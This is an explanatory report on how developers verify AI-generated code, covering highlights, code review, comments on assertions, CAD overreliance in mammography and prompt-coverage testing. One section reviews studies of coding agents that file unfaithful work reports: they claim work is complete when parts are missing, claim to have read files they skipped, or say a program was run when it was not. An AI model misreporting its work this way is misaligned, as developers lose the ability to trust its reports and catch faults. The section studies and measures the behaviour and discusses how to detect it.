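Tools still display generation probabilities. *TokenScope* (2026), for example, presents a tool that shows each token's uncertainty, the alternatives the model considered, and how both relate to the code's structure. This is useful for studying how a model reached its output, but generation probabilities are a poor choice for finding mistakes when a team can use one of the better methods.

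Judging by the RepoCod results, checking whether several generated programs agree is the most practical alternative for real projects. It needs no access to the model's internals and only a small set of labelled examples for rescaling. Like deleting phrases from the prompt, however, it multiplies the computation needed for generation. Probes take less computation to run, but they need training examples that resemble the project's own code.

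None of these studies tested the strongest current models. Gros and Devanbu describe the models they used as not quite frontier even in 2025, and Rathnasuriya and Yang tested only small open ones. Nobody appears to have repeated Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment with a predictor that had never seen edits to the participants' completions. To show whether highlights help programmers find faults or only finish sooner, such an experiment should include some programs with missing requirements and some that are entirely correct, and give participants enough time to finish.

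## Whether developers overlook what is not highlighted

Some programmers have taken unmarked code to be correct, and one participant in the FeatureSHAP survey feared overlooking parts that the highlighting left pale. Testing whether highlights cause such mistakes requires watching people look for known faults, but the survey collected only opinions. The closest behavioural evidence comes from code review, question answering and breast screening, where researchers know which cancers a computer failed to mark.

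### What the FeatureSHAP ratings can show

Vitale and colleagues showed each of their 37 participants six examples, three of generated code and three of generated summaries of code. Eighteen participants were PhD students, eight were master's students and seven worked in industry. For each task, the researchers chose a fairly short, a medium and a fairly long input, and GPT-4.1-nano produced the outputs. Participants saw each segment's share of the influence as a percentage and as a shade of colour.

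Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the most intensely highlighted parts were also the most important, which Vitale and colleagues treat as a measure of faithfulness. They also rated usefulness, meaning whether the highlights helped them understand the output, judge whether it matched the input, and decide whether to accept, change or reject it. The median was 4 for both faithfulness and usefulness, but one of the three code examples had a median of only 3 for faithfulness.

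These ratings can't show whether anyone missed a fault. A developer might see dark green on the averaging sentence of rounded_avg, accept the code without noticing that it lacks the −1 rule, and give the highlight a 5 because it made the decision feel easy. Another developer might notice the pale −1 rule in the explanation, call the function with 7 and 5, find the fault and also give the highlight a 5.

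To tell these two developers apart, researchers would have to know where the faults are and ask participants to find them. Vitale and colleagues chose their examples by length and say they weren't interested in whether the outputs were accurate. Every participant saw highlights on every example, so the researchers can't compare them with people who judged the same code without highlights. The ratings support Vitale and colleagues' claim that people perceive the highlights as faithful and useful.

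### Developers who start from an automated review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe, each with a Java and a Python version. (They are a different group from the Tufano and colleagues who studied code coverage.) Most of the issues, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain. About a fifth of the issues in Java and a third of those in Python were functional defects.

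Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, wrote 72 reviews of these programs. They wrote a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers had written this last kind of review themselves but told participants that it was generated automatically.

| Result | No review supplied | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
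|---|---|---|---|
| Average issues supplied | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Average supplied issues kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Average issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |

The GPT-4 reviews named 42 per cent of the planted issues on average, yet developers who started from them found no more planted issues than developers without a supplied review, who found half. If the developers who started from the reviews kept everything GPT-4 had found, they added about 8 percentage points out of a possible 58, or one in seven of the remaining issues. This figure is rough because it combines an average with a median.

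Tufano and colleagues conclude that the supplied review biased the developers towards the places it mentioned. Another possible explanation is that the issues GPT-4 missed were also hard for people to find. One was a serious bug in which a program converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. Separating the two explanations would require checking how often developers without a supplied review found the issues GPT-4 missed. This should be possible because Tufano and colleagues have published their data.

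The line counts are also weaker evidence than they look. Developers who reviewed the same program with GPT-4's help all started from the same comments and kept most of them, so their reviews were bound to overlap. A typical single review covered about as many lines with GPT-4's help as without it. The counts also record only where developers wrote comments, and a developer may read a line carefully without commenting on it.

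Tufano and colleagues warn that their study may be too small, and their statistical model supports this concern. It estimates that the GPT-4 review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error ranges from halving those odds to doubling them. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) nevertheless cites the experiment as showing that automated reviews lead reviewers to overlook problems elsewhere. The data are consistent with that claim but do not establish it.

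Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that suggests the opposite. Spadini and colleagues had 85 people review code with or without existing comments from other reviewers, and the comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have missed. Seeing one problem marked may sometimes remind a reviewer to look for similar ones.

### Highlights on right and wrong answers

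The supplied reviews contained written arguments as well as locations. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of colour by showing people the same answers with and without highlights. In their method, a language model uses matching colours to highlight the key facts in a question and then the places in its answer that use those facts. The model chooses these highlights itself as it writes, so they aren't attribution scores.

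The test used arithmetic problems and questions about short passages of text. The researchers selected 120 answers, half of them wrong, and made a second version of each by removing the highlights. They randomly assigned 63 students to see only highlighted answers or only plain ones. Each student judged ten answers, either per set of questions or in total, with up to two minutes for each answer.

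| | Plain answers | Highlighted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| Average seconds per answer | 62.4 | 47.3 |

Highlights made students more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers, but the increase was three times as large for wrong ones. Students accepted correct answers 51 percentage points more often than wrong ones without highlights and 39 points more often with them, so highlights made them worse at telling the two apart.

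The evidence for the harm is also stronger than the evidence for the benefit. If the two groups were about equal in size and the published spreads measure variation between students, the rise in wrong answers accepted is about 2.6 times its standard error, which would be unusual by chance, while the rise in correct answers accepted is only about 0.9 times its own.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that language models are usually right, and estimate that highlights would still improve people's overall accuracy on real collections of questions. At the rates in the table, this holds if the model answers more than about 75 per cent of the questions correctly. The calculation treats rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad, the model has to be right about 94 per cent of the time for the highlights to help overall. For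 a developer, merging faulty code may well be that much worse than rejecting correct code.

This experiment is good evidence of overreliance on highlights, at least under time pressure. It doesn't show that students neglected unhighlighted text, because the researchers didn't separate errors in highlighted text from errors elsewhere. Students may have read everything and found the highlighted answers more convincing.

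### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Breast screening lets researchers measure directly whether people neglect what software doesn't mark. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and a person then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Later tests show who had cancer, so researchers can count how many cancers people miss when the software has marked them and when it hasn't.

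In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 trained readers 60 cases with CAD marks. Thirty were cancers, including many the researchers chose because CAD had missed them. When the readers did badly, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD, to see whether the cases were simply difficult.

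| Cancers, grouped by what CAD did | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

The difficulty of the cases doesn't fully explain the result. Experienced readers who re-examined the cancers later helped the researchers identify six that were probably invisible on the images. Excluding those six, readers with CAD recalled 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54 per cent.

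The two groups of readers may still have differed, because the researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results and so couldn't assign readers at random. In the table, readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped, which may mean they were more reluctant to recall anyone, although this 9-point gap was not statistically significant. If that reluctance also accounts for 9 of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers, 16 points remain unexplained.

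A 2006 study led by Stephen Taplin (reported in HealthDay, 2006) avoids this problem by comparing radiologists with themselves. According to Patient Care Online, 19 radiologists read the same mammograms with and without CAD, six months apart. Overall, they found almost the same share of cancers, 62 per cent with CAD and 63.2 per cent without. But CAD helped them find the visible masses it marked and made them more likely to miss the ones it didn't.

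Other studies have found that CAD improves radiologists' average performance. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, another group of 19 radiologists identified cancer in 42.1 per cent of readings with CAD and 32.2 per cent without it, though they also recalled more healthy women. Newer AI systems do better still. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* reports that readers performed better on average with all three ways of using AI that it tested. These gains are compatible with Taplin's result, because a tool that marks most cancers can raise average performance even while readers miss more of the few it doesn't mark.

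Laboratory experiments give researchers more control because they can add cancers to the images. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained people with no medical background to search real mammograms, some of which had a cancer pasted in. Of every 100 cancers, CAD correctly marked 60, marked the wrong place for 20 and left 20 unmarked, and participants knew CAD could fail. They missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the image before the marks appeared than when the marks were there from the start. *The message matters* sums up this line of work as an over-reliance effect, in which people miss cancers that CAD fails to mark more often than they would without CAD.

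A missing mark could mislead someone in at least two ways. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may stop searching early, or may notice something odd and decide it is harmless because the computer didn't mark it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found some support for the second explanation. In one experiment, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when CAD had marked the wrong place. Telling people to look everywhere would help with the first problem but might do little for the second.

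### What carries over to code

The screening studies show that training doesn't protect people from relying on the absence of marks, and that harm can occur even when the average doesn't change. They also suggest that people are slow to notice when a tool gets worse. In the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, CAD missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about a third in an earlier trial with the same readers. Of the 20 readers, 10 answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial. A developer who has seen highlights work well on simple functions could be just as slow to notice when they stop helping on harder ones.

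Uncertainty highlights closely resemble CAD marks. Both show where something may be wrong, so a person can take the absence of a mark to mean that all is well. In the small Base 7 comparison, similar numbers of programmers missed an edge case with and without highlights, which neither confirms nor rules out such an effect in code.

Prompt highlights are hard to compare with marks on a mammogram, because their colours mean something different. An unmarked area on a mammogram suggests that there is nothing to find, whereas an uncoloured requirement may suggest that the model ignored it, which gives a developer a reason to check it. In the FeatureSHAP comments, one participant feared ignoring the pale parts and another planned to reword one. The screening studies can't be used to predict which reaction would be more common. Dark colours could also do harm if developers assume that the model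 has dealt with the requirements marked that way and don't check them.

A missing −1 branch also isn't anywhere in the program for a developer to spot, whereas a missed cancer is somewhere on the image. But the developer can run the function and has the prompt, which still states the −1 rule even if the tool gives it no colour. A film reader has no list of things to look for and has to decide from the image.

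How often faults occur probably matters in both settings. Kunar describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7 per cent of the time when it was present in half of the images, 16 per cent when it was in a tenth of them and 30 per cent when it was in one in a hundred. If the same happens in code review, developers will overlook a larger share of omissions as models make fewer of them.

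### An experiment with missing requirements

None of these studies had developers check generated code against a prompt with coloured requirements. An experiment on this would need programs that omit only the least coloured requirement. Researchers could generate many programs, test each requirement separately and keep the programs where the model itself left out that one. This would be better than deleting a branch by hand, because a highlight computed for the original program would explain code that the developer never sees. The faulty rounded_avg would qualify if the −1 rule had the lowest score.

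Developers would also judge programs that implement the most highlighted requirement but get it wrong, for example by rounding incorrectly, and programs with no fault. They would see some programs with highlights and others without, in random order, and no developer would see the same program twice. They would accept or reject each program and say what is wrong with the ones they reject. Rejecting a program for the wrong reason shouldn't count as finding the fault.

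The results could follow several patterns:

| Missing requirement with little colour | Wrong requirement with dark colour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Found less often with highlights | Found as often or more often | Colour draws attention away from the rest |
| Found more often | Found less often | Developers read pale as a warning and dark as done |
| Found less often | Found less often | Developers check less of everything |
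| Found more often | Found more often | Highlights help developers check |

Looking only at missing requirements would confuse the first pattern with the third and the second with the fourth. The correct programs are also needed, because developers who reject almost everything will find more faults too.

Another group of developers should see the same faulty programs with the colours swapped, so that the missing requirement is dark green and another is pale. Edge cases tend to have low scores, and people may overlook them whatever their colour. Showing the same omission in both colours separates the effect of the colour from the difficulty of the requirement. The position of the missing requirement in the prompt should vary too. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first.

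A record of what each developer did would help explain the results. If developers never call rounded_avg with n greater than m, they probably didn't think to check the −1 rule. If they run that call, see "0b0" and still accept the program, they noticed the behaviour and misjudged it. Eye tracking could show whether they read the rule at all. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that many studies have measured accuracy, but few have measured how CAD changes the way radiologists search.

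The experiment would have to be much larger than the ones on code described so far. Suppose developers find half of the missing requirements without highlights and 35 per cent with them. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 170 judgements of programs with missing requirements in each condition. With 30 judgements per condition, they would have the same chance only if highlights cut the detection rate from 50 per cent to about 17. If faults were as rare as they are in practice, researchers would need even more judgements, because developers would have to judge many correct programs for every faulty one.

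## Written explanations and developers' confidence in generated code

A written explanation of rounded_avg can include the sentence "Returns −1 if n is greater than m", which is either true or false of the code. If it is false, calling the function with 7 and 5 will show that. A highlight on the −1 rule can't be checked this way because it contains no statement about what the function does.

A written claim is therefore easier to check than a coloured highlight. But it can mislead a developer who compares it only with the prompt, because a comment can repeat the prompt's −1 rule even when the code lacks the branch that implements it.

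### Judging assertions with and without comments

Kaufman and Murali tested whether comments help programmers judge generated assertions. For each of 26 HumanEval functions, they used one correct and one incorrect assertion written by a language model. An assertion was incorrect if it would reject at least one right answer. Each assertion appeared either without a comment or with one of the four kinds described earlier: exact, under-specified, over-specified or incorrect.

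The 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten of these combinations. They had to assume that the function was correct, so they were judging only the assertion. They also rated how completely the assertion captured the function's behaviour, and how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 5.

Participants recognised 73.9 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing at random. Their average confidence was about 4 whether they were right or wrong. At these rates, if 90 per cent of generated assertions were correct, a programmer's approval would raise the chance that an assertion is correct to only 93 per cent.

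The worst result was for the function that returns the elements two lists share. Ninety-two per cent of participants recognised its correct assertion, but only 10 per cent noticed that the other was incorrect. These figures are rough, because each assertion received only about 14 judgements on average. Participants who rejected an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one.

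Before collecting data, Kaufman and Murali predicted that comments would improve these judgements, but they found no significant improvement, even with exact comments. Under-specified comments led to worse judgements than exact ones, with 0.58 times the odds of a right answer (p = 0.037). Participants were right 54.3 per cent of the time with under-specified comments, so this ratio implies about 67 per cent with exact ones. Yet under-specified comments raised average confidence from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25 (p = 0.005).

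The drop in accuracy is relative to exact comments, while the rise in confidence is relative to no comment. Accuracy was also lower than the 62.7 per cent measured without a comment, but Kaufman and Murali present that difference only as anecdotal. In their abstract, they attribute both effects to low-quality explanations, although the significant results concern only under-specified comments.

The finding about accuracy is also tentative because the researchers compared three kinds of comment against exact comments without correcting for multiple comparisons. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.017. The rise in confidence would remain statistically significant after a similar correction.

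Under-specified comments may mislead because they contain no false statements. The comment described earlier omits only the condition that the elements be unique. A reader who checks each part of the comment against the assertion finds a match every time, and nothing in the comment prompts a check for uniqueness.

### How programmers looked for errors

To find out how people reach these judgements, Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for five functions. They chose three functions with a large gap between the results for correct and incorrect assertions, and two with a small gap. All the comments were exact, so these sessions can't show how a poor comment misleads people.

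In 31 of the 50 judgements, participants first read the English description or comment and then checked their understanding against the code. They often looked for a part of the assertion to match each part of the description. This can reveal omissions. For example, one participant noticed that an assertion did not require all the inputs to be integers.

Comparing clauses is less useful when every clause has a counterpart but one counterpart is wrong. The assertion for the close-numbers function at the start of this report looks right until someone tries a list with two threes. In the main experiment, only 17.6 per cent of participants spotted that this assertion was incorrect. For rounded_avg, comparing clauses could expose the missing −1 branch but would probably miss a wrong rounding rule, because the code does contain a rounding step.

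Participants used a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases in which they thought an assertion was incorrect. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected an error and used the example to confirm it. They were less likely to test an assertion this way if it looked right. Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 judgements and got 7 of them wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38.

The completeness ratings were slightly better than guesses. For correct assertions, Kaufman and Murali compared the ratings with a measure of how many deliberately introduced bugs each assertion would catch. The correlation was 0.18, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Participants also gave correct assertions a higher average completeness rating (2.66) than incorrect ones (2.35).

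The correlation supports only a weak version of Kaufman and Murali's conclusion that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. With a correlation this weak, the higher-rated of two correct assertions would be the one that catches more bugs roughly 56 per cent of the time. The ratings also concern how much of a function's behaviour an assertion checks. Judging whether code implements every requirement in a prompt is a different task, and it may be easier when the prompt lists the requirements.

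Experience in programming, Python, writing assertions or using language models made no detectable difference to accuracy. The functions were short, and each assertion was a single statement. Kaufman and Murali expect longer code to make the problem worse, but they didn't test this.

### Trust and agreement in code review

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 participants to review nine real changes to a public collection of Python algorithms and decide whether to accept each one. Participants received GPT-4o's recommendation to accept or reject each change, with different amounts of explanation.

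Each participant saw three changes with only the recommendation and three with the model's reasons as well. For the other three, the tool also highlighted the relevant code and showed a longer explanation when the participant pointed at that code. GPT-4o chose these highlights itself, so they aren't attribution scores.

| Average result | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and explanations in the code |
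|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 66.7% | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| Seconds per change | 164 | 148 | 166 |

Compared with the recommendation alone, trust was significantly higher with the fullest explanations, and agreement was significantly higher with reasons. No other difference in trust or agreement was significant after correction, and the differences in time weren't significant either.

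These results don't show whether explanations improved participants' ability to judge a recommendation. Every recommendation matched the project's actual decision, so by that standard, participants who agreed more often were automatically right more often. The gain of 23 percentage points from adding reasons could mean that participants understood the changes better, or that the reasons would have persuaded them to accept any recommendation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding flawed recommendations in future work.

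Fuller explanations may also lead developers to question a recommendation more. Agreement was 12 points lower with explanations in the code than with reasons alone, though this difference narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.063). When participants explained their decisions, they expressed disagreement with the AI's reasoning, or uncertainty about it, only in the condition with the fullest explanations.

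One of these participants thought the AI's argument contradicted its recommendation to reject a change, and accepted the change, which the project had rejected. The project may have been wrong, or may have had reasons the participant couldn't see. Such a remark shows that someone questioned the AI, but not that doing so improved the decision.

Participants may also have agreed less often because there was too much to read. The reasons averaged 320 words and the explanations in the code another 473. Participants in that condition spent a median of 130 seconds on each change, so reading everything would have meant reading about six words a second, leaving no time to look at the code. Most participants probably read only part of the text.

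An error in the experiment's software also makes the comparison less reliable. It paired some code changes with certain kinds of explanation more often than with others, so part of the difference may come from the changes themselves. Fewer than half the participants reported a software development role.

### Does more explanation make people more careful?

The two experiments measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Kaufman and Murali measured how accurately people judged a mixture of correct and incorrect assertions, and how confident they were in their own judgement. Comments did not help them judge the assertions and sometimes made them more confident. In the code-review experiment, Gao and colleagues measured trust in the system and agreement with recommendations that were all correct. More explanation may have led participants to question the AI. A developer could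 trust a tool more, question its advice more often and still make no better decisions.

The explanations also had different purposes. A comment on an assertion described what the assertion checks, without recommending a decision. GPT-4o gave reasons for accepting or rejecting a change, and participants could dispute those reasons. Gao and colleagues had checked the quality of the AI's reviews by hand, whereas three of the four kinds of comment on assertions were deliberately defective.

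Extra scrutiny may not lead to better answers. Participants in the assertion experiment spent about 20 seconds longer when they had an exact comment than when they had none, but they weren't significantly more accurate. They may have spent that time comparing the comment with the assertion, although finding the error required comparing the assertion with the function.

Fuller explanations would improve decisions only if people rejected more of the flawed recommendations without rejecting too many good ones. Suppose the 12-point drop in agreement with good recommendations is real and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If half the recommendations were flawed, agreement with the flawed ones would have to fall by more than 12 points for decisions to improve overall. If only one in ten were flawed, no fall would be large enough to offset the additional rejections of good recommendations. These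 thresholds would be lower if accepting faulty code were much worse than rejecting good code.

### Warned, paid and still missing flaws

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) removed false explanations and too much trust in the AI, two common reasons people miss errors. The participants were ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 wrote and ran code to answer eight questions about a television company's sales. Participants saw only a description of the method and results, which the researchers had edited where necessary to describe the code accurately and fully.

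Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words and list any shortcomings. The three who did best would receive a $6 bonus on top of the base payment of $8.

Participants still missed many serious flaws. One question asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. Half the participants noticed this. Nobody noticed some other flaws that could have led to bad business decisions. Participants found problems in both the technical and the business content, but no flaw was caught by everyone.

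Missing steps were harder to notice than wrong ones. When the AI had to add new variables that might help predict sales, no participant named the ones it should have included. Most also failed to notice that its account of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which marketing professionals would be expected to know about. The explanations described the code accurately, so they did not mention the steps it left out. Fok and Weld similarly object that an account of how an AI reached its answer rarely lets a person verify that answer.

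Virk and Liu then showed 18 other professionals descriptions divided into clear steps. For half the tasks, they also listed two alternatives to each step. Eight of nine people who saw only the steps noticed the pricing error, compared with four of nine who also saw alternatives. These groups are too small to rule out chance. Alternatives seemed to help with four of the eight tasks, though the flaws participants found in those tasks were usually unrelated to the alternatives listed.

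The study had no group without warnings or explanations, so it can't show how much either helped. Developers can read and run the code, which these participants could not. A prompt such as the one for rounded_avg also states its edge case, but a broad question about why sales peaked doesn't list what a complete answer must cover, so the participants had to work that out themselves.

### How often agents report work they did not do

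A coding agent usually ends a task with a written report, and a developer who has been away may read little else. Researchers can compare these reports with the agent's log, which records the files it opened, the edits it made and the commands it ran.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real development sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 per cent). They call these reports "unfaithful", meaning that the agent's records don't support a claim, not that an explanation misrepresents what drove the model's output. The 162 reports include some with wrong counts or unproven diagnoses, so at most 37 per cent of all the reports claimed work that was missing.

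Yang and colleagues classified the problems in a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69 per cent, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In the largest group, 32 per cent of all the claims, the agent said the work was complete when a required part was missing or a problem remained. In one case, the agent changed a form and the code behind it, ran a successful build and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the same page still lacked the requested drop-down list.

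Another 21 per cent described how the code would behave under a condition it didn't handle. One task required the same database indexes (structures that speed up searches) for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but for tables with a certain kind of key, the code stopped before it created the indexes. Such faults resemble the missing −1 branch. The agent had done real work, but neither its code nor the tests covered the missing case.

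These percentages describe only problems that users noticed. The same is true of *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analysed 20,574 sessions and counted a problem only when a developer corrected the agent or objected. Inaccurate reports made up 22.58 per cent of the problems it found. The analysis would miss a false report if the developer believed it and moved on.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided this gap by setting the tasks themselves. They asked agents running on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files, then checked the logs for which files each agent had read. A single line unique to a file was enough to count it as read. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly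 claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it didn't disclose the omission.

In these tasks, an agent's claim to have read every file was therefore poor evidence that it had. Even if every agent that read all the files said so, 53 per cent of such claims would be false. Agents that made false claims missed 58 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had read every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading and warn against applying these rates to other work. The agents were also reviewing files rather than writing code.

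The descriptions that coding agents write for reviewers of pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes, appear far more accurate. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found that 1.7 per cent had a description that differed strongly from the changes. The researchers also checked 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by hand. The most common problem, at 45 per cent, was a claim of changes that the agent hadn't made.

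| Study | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from real sessions | 37.2% had a false or unsupported claim |
| Smyth and colleagues | 1,140 file reviews | 35.9% falsely claimed complete coverage |
| Gong and colleagues | 23,247 pull-request descriptions | 1.7% differed strongly from the changes |

The much lower rate for pull requests is at least partly due to the method. Gong and colleagues used an automatic score that compares the length of a description with the size of the change, checks whether the agent changed the types of file mentioned, and compares the wording with the type of task. The score found only 55 per cent of the descriptions that people had judged misaligned, and it was designed to ignore partial mismatches. It could easily pass a description that claims a −1 branch if the agent had changed the right Python file but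 left out the branch.

Maintainers accepted 115 of the 406 pull requests with strongly inconsistent descriptions (28 per cent), compared with 80 per cent of the others. The lower rate doesn't mean that they noticed false claims. More than half the inconsistent descriptions came from GitHub Copilot, and maintainers accepted 3.4 per cent of those pull requests. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and signs of unfinished work, which suggests that some of these pull requests contained little to accept.

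Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that an agent's final message mentioned only about one in eleven of its actions. This isn't necessarily a fault, since most developers don't need a list of every file an agent opened. But if a report doesn't mention a test of the −1 rule, the developer is left unsure whether the agent ran one.

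Reports can be checked automatically, but how well depends on the checker. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small language model compare claims with logs. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person had judged unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from its estimate of how often claims were false. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a list of common reporting problems and the agent's full log. It found 87 per cent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 per cent of its warnings were correct. Without the list, it found 60 per cent of those claims.

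An agent's admission that its work is incomplete seems more reliable than a claim that it is finished. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building and improving other agents, found nine final reports that the agents' records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. In one false report, GPT-5.6 Sol claimed its final program produced the required output in both test cases, although it had never run that version.

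## Tests derived from the prompt's requirements

A developer who doubts an agent's report can run tests, but passing tests are reassuring only if they check the prompt's requirements. The faulty rounded_avg showed that tests can execute every line of a program and still miss an omitted requirement. Tambon and colleagues therefore measure tests against the prompt. Their criterion, Prompt Coverage Adequacy, is the share of the prompt's requirements that at least one test covers, and it is calculated without using the code.

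### Computing prompt coverage

A rule-based parser first picks out the sentences that state requirements and leaves out the function signature, type annotations and example tests. For rounded_avg, this produces the three requirements listed at the start of this report.

A language model then provides a measure of how well each test fits the requirements. The measure is called surprise, or entropy, and it is high when the model gives the text of the test a low probability. For a test T made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, and a set of requirements R, it is

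H(T | R) = −(1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, R)

The next step uses a technique called spotlighting to steer the model's attention towards one requirement. As a language model processes a token, it mixes in information from other tokens, using attention weights that add up to 1. Spotlighting raises the weights on a chosen sentence wherever their total is below a target, which Tambon and colleagues set at 0.1. Suppose the −1 rule has 4 per cent of the attention at some point. Spotlighting multiplies its weights by 0.1/0.04, or 2.5, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 again, which leaves the rule with about 9.4 per cent.

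A test covers requirement Rᵢ if

H(T | R with Rᵢ spotlighted) − H(T | R) < τ

where τ is a threshold of zero or less. The idea is that extra attention to a relevant requirement should make the test more predictable, while extra attention to an irrelevant one distracts the model from the sentences that matter.

This measure becomes unreliable for long tests, so Tambon and colleagues instead ask the model whether the test follows from the requirements and measure the surprise of a single token that means yes. Spotlighting also causes small changes in surprise that are unrelated to coverage, so they tuned τ on a few training examples.

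The table applies the shortcut to the test that expects −1 from rounded_avg(7, 5). The probabilities are invented, and τ is −0.05.

| Spotlighted requirement | Probability of "yes" | Surprise | Change | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.357 | – | – |
| Averaging | 0.66 | 0.416 | +0.059 | No |
| Rounding and conversion | 0.71 | 0.342 | −0.014 | No |
| The −1 rule | 0.82 | 0.198 | −0.158 | Yes |

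A set of tests is scored by the fraction of requirements it covers. Using Qwen2.5-Coder, Tambon and colleagues found that the tests with inputs 1 and 5 and with inputs 7 and 13 each cover averaging and rounding, while only the test with inputs 7 and 5 covers the −1 rule. Without that test, the score is two out of three and the method flags the −1 rule as uncovered, so the developer knows which test to write. The flag would appear even if the program implemented the rule correctly, so it indicates a gap in the tests and not necessarily a fault in the code.

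The calculation takes little compute compared with deleting phrases and generating the code again. Ten tests and eight requirements need at most 90 single-token predictions. The calculation requires access to a model's attention weights, which commercial services don't offer, but the model used to judge the tests doesn't have to be the one that wrote the code. Tambon and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 12 billion, both small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

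### Whether prompt coverage leads to better tests

Tambon and colleagues evaluated the criterion on HumanEval+ and 112 LiveCodeBench programming-contest problems collected in 2025. Two Qwen2.5-Coder models of other sizes generated ten programs for each problem, some correct and some faulty.

Test sets with higher prompt coverage detected more faults, even among sets of the same size. For sets of three tests on HumanEval+, raising the coverage score from 0 to 1 increased the estimated chance of detecting a fault by 39 percentage points when Qwen2.5-Coder judged coverage and by 15 points when Gemma3 did. On LiveCodeBench, the increases were 7 and 9 points, respectively. All these effects were smaller for larger test sets.

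The researchers then used coverage to guide GPT-4.1-nano in writing new tests for 88 faulty HumanEval+ programs and 68 faulty LiveCodeBench programs whose faults a random selection of tests had missed. They gave the model either the faulty program with the unexecuted lines marked, for code coverage, or the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked, for prompt coverage.

A new test triggered a fault if the faulty program and a correct one behaved differently on it. The test detected the fault if the faulty program failed it and the correct one passed.

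| Faulty programs | HumanEval+: code coverage | HumanEval+: prompt coverage | LiveCodeBench: code coverage | LiveCodeBench: prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault triggered | 54 (61%) | 81 (92%) | 35 (51%) | 52 (76%) |
| Fault detected | 16 (18%) | 43 (49%) | 16 (24%) | 39 (57%) |
| Detected only with this guidance | 4 | 31 | 5 | 28 |

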